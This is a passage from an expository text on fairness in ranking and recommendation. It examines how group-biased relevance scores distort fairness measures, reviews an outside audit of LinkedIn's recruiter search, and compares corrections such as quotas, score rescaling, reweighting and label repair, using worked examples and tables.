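3. Shuffling gives each film exactly its target, so the loss is 0.

A fair system would instead shuffle the 100 films with the highest true values, 50 from each group. It would include 24 women-led films that are irrelevant by the biased scores and leave out 24 men-led films that are relevant by those scores. Each of these 48 films misses its target by 0.21, for a loss of 48 × 0.21² ≈ 2.1. If the targets came from true values, the losses would be reversed, with 0 for the fair system and 2.1 for the biased one.

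### The damage in simulations

Vardasbi and colleagues analysed what happens to both measures and to ranking quality when clicks equal β times relevance. They illustrate the problem with four job applicants, two from each of two equally qualified groups. The first group's applicants rank 1st and 4th and the second group's rank 2nd and 3rd, so the second group gets 79% of the first group's exposure.

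Suppose employers click on the second group less, with a β of 0.7. The measured DTR is then 0.79 / 0.7 = 1.13, so the ranking seems to favour the second group. Swapping the applicants in places 3 and 4 makes the ranking less fair, because it lowers the second group's exposure to 71% of the first group's. But it also lowers the measured DTR to 1.01, which is almost the ideal value of 1.

Their formulas for the damage depend on ν, the share of the affected group's relevant items that still score at least as high as the other group's weakest relevant item. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is relevant,

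ν = 2 − 1/β, or 0 if this is negative

so ν is 0.75 for a β of 0.8, and 0.33 for a β of 0.6. At 0.5 or below, none of the group's relevant items score high enough. The consequences are:

- **Ranking quality** falls roughly in a straight line as ν falls. The measure is NDCG, which has a maximum of 1 and gives most credit for relevant items near the top.
- **The DTR target**, meaning the affected group's ideal exposure relative to the other group's, is multiplied by ν.
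- **The EEL target** shifts by an amount proportional to log(number of relevant items / number that appear relevant).

The researchers then took data sets with known relevance, multiplied one group's values by β with some random variation, and measured the effect. The table shows the quality of the top ten results and the factor by which the DTR target changed:

| Data | Groups | NDCG, β = 0.8 | NDCG, β = 0.6 | DTR factor, β = 0.8 | DTR factor, β = 0.6 |
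|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo web search | artificial | 0.987 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.641 |
| MSLR web search | artificial | 0.975 | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.627 |
| Indian engineering entrance exam | women and men | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.799 | 0.600 |
| MovieLens | American and other films | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.800 | 0.602 |
| Academic search, 2020 | authors with high and low citation records | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.815 | 0.627 |

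The DTR factor is close to β, so the damage is milder than the formula predicts. This is probably because the formula treats every item as either relevant or irrelevant, while relevance in these data is graded, and an average of graded scores falls by exactly the bias factor.

In MovieLens, the quality of the top ten hardly changed, although the exposure target for the affected films fell by 20% or 40%. A platform that monitored only ranking quality would have seen almost no sign of that drop.

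Training a ranking model on the biased data also lowered its quality on new searches. For Yahoo, NDCG fell from 0.649 without bias to 0.615 at a β of 0.8 and 0.580 at 0.6. For MSLR, it fell from 0.320 to 0.283 and 0.265 at the same β values. In percentage terms, these losses are larger than those in the table at a β of 0.8 but smaller at 0.6. The effect on the model's DTR was less consistent. At a β of 0.8, it dropped from 0.477 to 0.319 for Yahoo, but only from 0.681 to 0.675 for MSLR.

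These experiments show what a given β would do, but they don't measure how large β is on any real platform. Vardasbi and colleagues also limit their model to cases with a shared standard of relevance, such as choosing students or job applicants. There is something like a shared standard for whether a film is a war film, but not for whether a particular person would enjoy it.

### What relevance scores need before they can guide fairness

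Balagopalan and colleagues set out five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to decide who deserves exposure:

- **Credibility:** items that are truly more relevant have higher scores on average.
- **Consistency:** scores settle down as the system collects more data.
- **Stability:** training the system again, with only random details changed, gives similar scores.
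- **Comparability:** the ratio between two items' or groups' scores matches the ratio between their true values.
- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

Scores with a group bias can still meet the conditions that are easiest to check. If β is always 0.9, the scores are perfectly consistent and stable, and they are credible within each group. But they aren't comparable between groups, and DTR depends on that comparability. Checking comparability requires true values, so collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

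Each common source of relevance scores has weaknesses. Paid annotators can't cover a whole catalogue and often give only yes-or-no answers. Measures of topical match are noisy and vary with the method. A model's predictions may not carry over to new searches. Clicks are also yes-or-no data, reflect users' biases, and may be too few.

The researchers tested click-based scores in a simulation with two artificial data sets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. A model learned from simulated users' clicks, corrected for the position of the results. The scores met the first three conditions on all three data sets but failed on comparability and availability. For individual items, the rank correlation between scores and true relevance was only 0.09 to 0.27. The availability failure is less informative, because every item had a score. The distribution of the scores differed from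 that of true relevance, partly because the true labels were grades and the predictions were continuous.

The averages for whole groups were much more accurate. In the Wikipedia data, one group's true relevance was 1.04 times the other's, and the predicted ratio was 1.02. As a result, using predicted instead of true relevance changed a measure much like DTR only slightly, for instance from 2.18 to 2.21. In some tests with groups of unequal size, the system looked fairer than it was. But the simulated users had no prejudice against either group. Ordinary errors in click-based scores can largely average out within groups, as they did here, but a shared bias against one group would not.

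### An outside audit of LinkedIn

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters is one of the few large systems with a published fairness target. Geyik and colleagues describe reordering its results so that, at every point down the list, each gender's share is close to its share of the people who match the search. In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn found that this raised the average MinSkew@100 from −0.259 to −0.011, meaning that the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%.

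In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the tool without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches from New York on Recruiter Lite, a limited version of the tool, collecting results for about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were plain job titles, for which they recorded the first 200 results. The other 38 were detailed searches based on job advertisements, narrow enough that they could usually collect nearly everyone who matched.

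They inferred gender from first names, and the result agreed with their own judgement in 95% of 5,700 profiles that they checked by hand. These are the averages for 72 searches, many repeated over several days:

| Places (k) | Average MinSkew@k | 95% interval | Approximate share of expected places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | 76% |
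| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | 81% |

All four are significantly below LinkedIn's −0.011 (p < 0.001). In the 12 detailed searches with the most complete data, women tended to be under-represented near the top, and the gap mostly faded further down. Women's skew ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5, while men's mostly stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. Some of this contrast is arithmetic: if women are 20% of the matching candidates and get 10% of the places, their skew is −0.69, while men's is only 0.12.

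A benchmark of −0.011 is also very strict for a list of 25. If half the candidates are women, the most even list possible has 12 of one gender and 13 of the other, which gives a MinSkew of −0.04. The researchers subtracted this unavoidable skew in the 12 searches, and the pattern remained.

A bigger problem is that chance alone can produce skew. With equal groups and a large pool of candidates, random lists of 25 would have an average MinSkew of about −0.19, roughly half of what the audit found. When the researchers looked at randomly ordered results, women's average skew in the top 25 was −0.105. In LinkedIn's order, it was −0.253 for job-title searches but only −0.144 for detailed searches, with wide variation between searches. The audit is therefore strong evidence that these lists did not meet the target LinkedIn described in 2019, but weaker evidence that women did worse than they would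 have in a random order.

The lists may have missed the target because the researchers had to leave out people outside the searcher's extended network, whose details Recruiter Lite hides. A list that was balanced before this omission might not be balanced afterwards. LinkedIn may also have changed its method since 2019. Unlike LinkedIn in its own outcome tests, the researchers did not know what happened to the candidates, so they could not test whether the relevance scores underestimated women. The researchers found no consistent pattern for race, but their race labels were much less reliable.

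Behzad and colleagues also measured how long people stayed on the lists, which no measure of a single list can capture. Their churn rate is the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. In the detailed searches, 45% of women and 38% of men in the top 25 had dropped out by the next day. Across 48 searches, women's churn was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50, after adjusting for the number of days. The difference was not significant in the top 75 or 100.

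The researchers could not tell whether people dropped out of the top 25 because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the results. Women may also have been closer to the bottom of the list, where a small change in score is enough to push someone out. Other women may replace those who leave, so higher churn does not necessarily mean fewer women on the list. But a recruiter who comes back after a few days is less likely to find the same woman again than the same man.

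## Correcting the selection, and when correction fails

If bias lowers a whole group's scores but leaves its films in the right order, a quota can raise the quality of a list. This works without an estimate of the bias, as long as the quota takes the right number of top-scoring films from each group. In the earlier example with a β of 0.8, the top 100 films were all men-led and had a mean true value of 0.90. Taking the 50 highest-scoring films from each group restores the best list, with a mean of 0.95.

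The difficulty is knowing the right numbers. They depend on how good the groups really are, which is what the biased scores hide.

### Reserving one place

The simplest quota reserves a single place. In 2002 the US National Football League adopted the Rooney Rule, which requires a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions of it. Critics object that a shortlist without minority candidates may simply contain the strongest people. Kleinberg and Raghavan used their model of biased selection to work out when this objection is right.

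The rule changes a list only if no one from the group is on it. The committee then replaces its lowest-ranked finalist with the group's best candidate. Expected quality rises if the added candidate, given that they lost the biased comparison, is worth more on average than the finalist they replace.

Suppose the bias is so extreme that the committee ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the other, and it picks two finalists. If true values follow a power law, the reserved place raises expected quality when

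r > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

where r is the size of the underscored group divided by the size of the other. With a δ of 1, the group has to be at least a quarter as large. The best of 250 candidates is then worth as much on average as the second best of 1,000. With a δ of 0.1, where a few candidates tower over the rest, 7% is enough. Whatever the δ, a group 37% as large as the other is always large enough.

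Milder bias makes the rule less useful. With equal groups, a δ of 1 and two finalists, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula shows that the rule helps only when β is below about 0.54. At a β of 0.8, the newcomer is better than the finalist they replace only a third of the time, because when a mildly biased committee passes over a whole group, it often has good reason. At the same β, the rule also lowers the expected quality of lists of three and four, but it raises that of lists of five, where the last finalist is weaker. It would rarely change a list of five, since only about one in twelve would leave the group out. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in a large pool, adding places never turns a helpful rule into a harmful one.

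Relevance scores usually have a maximum, which makes the rule more likely to improve the selection. The same paper proves this for two places and groups of equal size. If the bias keeps one group's scores clearly below the maximum, reserving a place for that group raises expected quality in any sufficiently large pool. The reason is that the best candidates of both groups in a large pool are close to the maximum in actual quality, and the best of one group is on average better than the second best of the other.

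The league raised its requirement to two candidates in 2020. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies larger quotas like this one and whether selectors become less biased after seeing how good the added candidates are. A recommender could improve in a similar way only if its engineers retrained it on how viewers responded to the added films.

### A proportional share

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the idea from one place to a whole ranking. Its quota requires a minimum share of films from the underscored group at every point down the list, so a system cannot put all of those films at the bottom.

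They assume that true values in both groups come from the same distribution. The best list of k films then contains, on average,

k × (films in the group / films in the catalogue)

from that group, whatever the shape of the distribution. β does not appear in the formula. For evenly spread values, they also prove that a quota equal to this share recovers nearly all the lost value when the list is long. Their formulas give the figures in the example above, 0.95 with the quota and 0.90 without it.

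The best list of 100 films rarely has exactly 50 from each group. With two groups of 500, chance alone would usually put the number from either group between 41 and 59. A quota of 50 therefore sometimes replaces a film that belongs on the list with one that is nearly as good.

Celis and colleagues tested the quota on the scores of about 385,000 people who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009. They treated the scores as true, multiplied women's scores by a β of 0.25 or 0.5, and selected 100 candidates from 1,000. A well-chosen quota recovered almost all the lost value. Most smaller quotas also helped, as long as they did not exceed women's share of the candidates. Without bias, only very high quotas did noticeable harm.

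A second test shows a limit of proportional quotas. The researchers assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised women's scores until their average matched men's. With 10,000 places to fill, quotas between 11% and 19.4% raised the average ability of those admitted, and the best quota was 15%. Women were about 25% of the candidates, so a proportional quota would have lowered the average. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 points compared with 52 for men, so fewer women were at the very top even after the adjustment. A proportional quota gives the best list only if the groups are alike near the cut-off, which equal averages do not guarantee.

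### The same scores, two possible truths

The assumption that the groups are equal matters most when nobody can check it. Suppose a system has two groups of 500 films each. The first group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the second group's from 0 to 0.8. The top 100 films all come from the first group and have a mean score of 0.90.

If bias has multiplied the second group's scores by a β of 0.8, equal quotas raise the mean true value to 0.95. If the scores are correct, the 50 films from the second group are worth 0.76 on average, and the same quotas lower the mean to 0.855. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as blind judgements or the outcomes of selected films, can show whether the quotas will help or harm.

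The truth may also lie in between. This table shows the list's mean true value for different quotas, depending on how much of the gap is bias:

| Places for the second group | All of the gap is bias | Half is bias | None is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| 26 | 0.938 | 0.913 | 0.888 |
| 50 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.855 |

Equal quotas do better than no quota even if slightly less than half of the gap is bias. A small quota is much less risky. Reserving ten places gains 0.018 if the whole gap is bias and loses only 0.002 if none of it is. The loss is small because the second group's ten best films are nearly as good as the films they replace, even when the scores are right. Recommending those ten films also produces ratings and other outcomes, which the platform can use to find out whether the gap is bias.

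A platform that judges a quota by its own scores will always see a loss. In the example, the mean score falls by 5%, from 0.90 to 0.855, even when the list has improved. The same caution applies to *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), which models an employer who searches for the best candidates using signals that may be biased. With 20 places and a bias factor of 0.7, requiring equal selection of both groups on average reduced expected utility by less than 6%. This calculation treats the signals as accurate. If they understate one group, the true loss is smaller, and the requirement may even produce a gain.

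In the model from *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, by contrast, the gap is real, because one group expects less reward and so makes less effort. A quota would therefore lower the average merit of those selected. The paper instead considers selecting more people and raising what the group can expect to gain, and calculates which combination of the two reaches a given level of representation at the lowest cost.

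### Quotas under diminishing returns

The results for proportional quotas apply when a list's value is the sum of its films' values. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the guarantee no longer holds under a diminishing-returns objective. Their theorem covers any quota that caps each group at a fixed share of the list, at a multiple of its share of the catalogue, or at a combination of the two. For every such quota and every fraction ε, however small, there is some choice of objective, group sizes, bias factors and true values for which the resulting list is almost certainly worth no more than ε times the best one.

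A quota of this kind controls how many films come from each group, but bias can also distort how many come from each category. Suppose a list has 100 places and every film has a true value of 1. The system values dramas at their total score and comedies at three times the square root of theirs:

F(S) = total score of the dramas + 3 × √(total score of the comedies)

With correct scores, the first comedy adds 3, the second adds 1.24 and the third adds 0.95, which is less than another drama would add. The best list has two comedies and 98 dramas, and is worth 102.

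Now suppose 99% of the films in both categories belong to a group with a β of 0.01. A proportional quota gives this group 99 places and the other group one. Each underscored drama appears to add 0.01, and each underscored comedy slightly more, because the square root rises steeply while the total is small. The system therefore picks 100 comedies, worth 3 × √100 = 30. The list loses 70% of its value even though both groups have their proportional share.

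This bias is extreme. With a β of 0.5, the system would choose four or five comedies instead of two and lose at most about 0.5%. The theorem shows that no quota is safe in every case, but not that proportional quotas usually do badly.

### Setting the categories first

Mehrotra and Vishnoi propose an algorithm that decides how many places each category deserves before it fills them. It needs one group whose scores are known to be correct, and it learns the categories' shares from that group alone:

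1. Take only the unbiased group's films, and multiply their scores by the number of films in the catalogue divided by the number in the group, so that they stand in for the whole catalogue.
2. Start a trial list with this group's best √k films from each category.
3. Keep adding the film that increases the list's value most, until the trial list has the group's proportional share of the k places.
4. Count the films in each category and scale the counts up to k places.
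5. Fill each category's places with the highest-scoring films from every group, in proportion to the groups' sizes.

The biased scores affect only the last step, which compares films within a group and a category, where their order is still correct.

Suppose the two groups in the drama and comedy example are the same size. The trial list has 50 places. Without step 2, it would contain one comedy and 49 dramas, which scales up to the best list. But step 2 puts ten comedies on it, because √100 is 10, so the final list has 20 comedies and 80 dramas. That list is worth 93, about 9% less than the best. Step 2 is meant to prevent unreliable estimates from very few films. It takes up a negligible share of the places in a long list, but in a short one it can do more harm than a mild bias.

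The algorithm's guarantee accordingly holds only for very long lists. It promises at least 1 − ε of the best possible value, with probability at least 1 − ε, once k reaches a size that grows in proportion to

m⁸ / (ε⁴ × τ⁴ × γ¹⁰)

m is the number of categories, γ is the smallest group's share of the catalogue, and τ describes how much true values vary, with 1 meaning not at all. For an ε of 0.1, three categories, a smallest group of 25% and a τ of 1, the bound is about 7 × 10¹³ places, ignoring constants and logarithms, while Spotify's automatic playlists have 50. Mehrotra and Vishnoi did not try to find the smallest bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer places in practice, but the evidence for lists of realistic length has to come from experiments.

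In the two playlist simulations, the algorithm kept more than 95% of the best possible value even when β was close to zero. For groups of equal size, it kept more than 99% in the paper's main chart, compared with as little as 85% without correction. The algorithm also did well in the Spotify simulation, which breaks two of the algorithm's assumptions because a song can count towards several goals and the bias affected only popularity. The chart compares the algorithm only with the uncorrected system, so it does not show how much of the loss a plain proportional quota would have recovered. On real films, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

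Finding an unbiased group may be the hardest requirement to meet. If stereotypes caused both the action gap in MovieLens and the reverse gap in romance, neither group would have correct scores in every genre. An algorithm that learned from men-led films would then reserve too few places for romance.

### Rescaling the scores

Vardasbi and colleagues correct the scores themselves, which a quota leaves unchanged. They estimate β and divide the affected group's scores by it. Engineers can estimate the effect of an item's place in a list by moving the item, but no one can move an item to another social group, so the method again assumes that true values have the same distribution in both groups. It tries many values of β and keeps the one that makes the two groups' scores most alike under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

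Doing this separately for each search would erase real differences between groups. Suppose that women-led films have an average relevance of 0.6 for one search and 0.4 for another, men-led films have 0.4 and 0.6, and β is 0.8. These are the scores that a system would infer from clicks:

| Search | Women-led | Men-led | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
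| Both together | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Dividing by each search's own ratio would wrongly make the groups equal in both searches, whereas dividing by the pooled ratio of 0.80 restores the true values of 0.6 and 0.4. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore pool searches where they expect similar bias. An advantage of this rescaling over a fixed quota is that a group can still get more places in searches where it is more relevant.

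They tested the method on the data sets in which they had simulated bias. The results for a true β of 0.6 are below. A perfect correction would bring both NDCG and the DTR factor to 1.

| Data | Estimated β | NDCG before | NDCG after | DTR factor before | DTR factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo web search | 0.626 | 0.885 | 0.988 | 0.641 | 0.941 |
| MSLR web search | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.966 | 0.627 | 0.926 |
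| Indian engineering entrance exam | 0.547 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.600 | 0.901 |
| MovieLens, by country | 0.612 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0.958 |
| Academic search, 2020 | 0.614 | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.627 | 0.941 |

Models trained on the corrected scores also improved. On new searches, their NDCG recovered to 0.645 on Yahoo and 0.309 on MSLR, close to the 0.649 and 0.320 of models trained without bias.

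The estimate of β was least accurate for the entrance exam, where it was about 9% too low. It was also about 9% too low when the true β was 0.8. In the full exam data, women's average score, measured from the lowest score anyone received, was about 8% below men's. The method's estimate of bias probably included this difference, although the experiment treated the scores as true.

The correction can fail when the real difference between the groups is much larger. It improved the ranking in 30 of 32 versions of the two web search data sets. In the other two, the affected group's true average was only about 0.3 times the other group's. The correction can also fail when too few searches are pooled. At a β of 0.8, pooling fewer than about ten searches left the ranking worse than no correction, and at a β of 0.6 the method needed about 100. But a single estimate still improved the results when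 the pool was mixed, with half the searches at a β near 0.6 and half near 0.8.

Whether rescaling works also depends on the form of the bias. If a tenth of raters give every women-led film the lowest mark, no single divisor will restore the true averages, but a quota still works because the women-led films stay in order relative to one another. Celis and colleagues similarly point out that a deliberately prejudiced judge who expects rescaling can give a group even lower scores.

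### Changing the weights

Many scores are weighted sums of several measures, and engineers can change the weights until the top k contains enough items from each group. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) recommends this partly for legal reasons. Quotas imposed after scoring can amount to different criteria for different groups, which a court might reject, whereas new weights apply to everyone.

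A set of scoring weights that works for one group can fail another. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits 500 applicants and wants at least 200 women and 50 Black students among them. Selecting by its scores would admit only 150 women and 30 Black students. A small change in the weights might meet the gender target but still miss the racial one, so the paper's method searches for weights that meet all the targets together.

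In a film recommender, the equivalent would be to rely less on how often reviewers write "war" and more on a measure that stereotypes affect less. This improves accuracy only if such a measure exists. If every input understates the relevance of women-led films, the search may choose an input that raises their scores for an irrelevant reason. The list will then have the right proportion of women-led films but include the wrong ones.

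### Repairing the labels

Quotas, rescaling and new weights all adjust the scores of a model that has already learned from faulty labels. Correcting those labels would also improve the model's scores for films that nobody has judged.

Asking more people, as with the tag survey, would remove only the errors they do not share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth when it comes to averaging away bias:

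effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation between its members' biases. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve judges reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would. Averaging also shrinks random error to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's scores look much more reliable than a single judge's but are nearly as biased.

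Having several systems choose separately can increase the disparity between groups. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, study two institutions that select from the same candidates, all of whom prefer the first. Both multiply one group's scores by β, but the second institution may look at different qualities. Suppose β is 0.95, the groups are equal, and each institution takes 5% of the candidates. If both use the same scores, their equations give the affected group a selection rate 0.63 times the other group's. If the scores are unrelated, the ratio falls to 0.37. Two institutions with the same scores together select the top 10%, while two with unrelated scores each select their own top 5%, and selecting a smaller share excludes more of the group whose scores are reduced.

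Another approach is to correct for each judge's bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates how far each judge favours one group when comparing items in pairs, and allows for this when computing the ranking. Comparing judges can show that some are more biased than others, but it can't distinguish a bias they all share from a real difference between the groups. The algorithm therefore assumes that there is no real difference, as proportional quotas do. It also assumes that each judge's bias is constant, so it would not fit someone who underrates only the best women-led films.

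For the tag genome, estimates for individual survey respondents would be rough, because each person gave only about 87 answers, spread over many tags, and a minority of those answers would concern women-led films.

Using blind judgements requires a weaker assumption than treating the groups as equal. In the earlier example, knowing who led the film accounted for 0.07 of a 0.15 gap, so engineers could raise the women-led films' labels by 0.07 and leave the remaining 0.08. A method that assumes equal groups would remove the whole gap. Engineers would need blind judgements for only a sample of films, because they could apply the average correction to the rest of the labels and then retrain the model.

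A model trained on accurate labels can still go wrong by relying on inputs that differ between groups, such as the wording of reviews. After retraining, engineers would therefore need to compare its new scores with blind judgements of films it has not seen.
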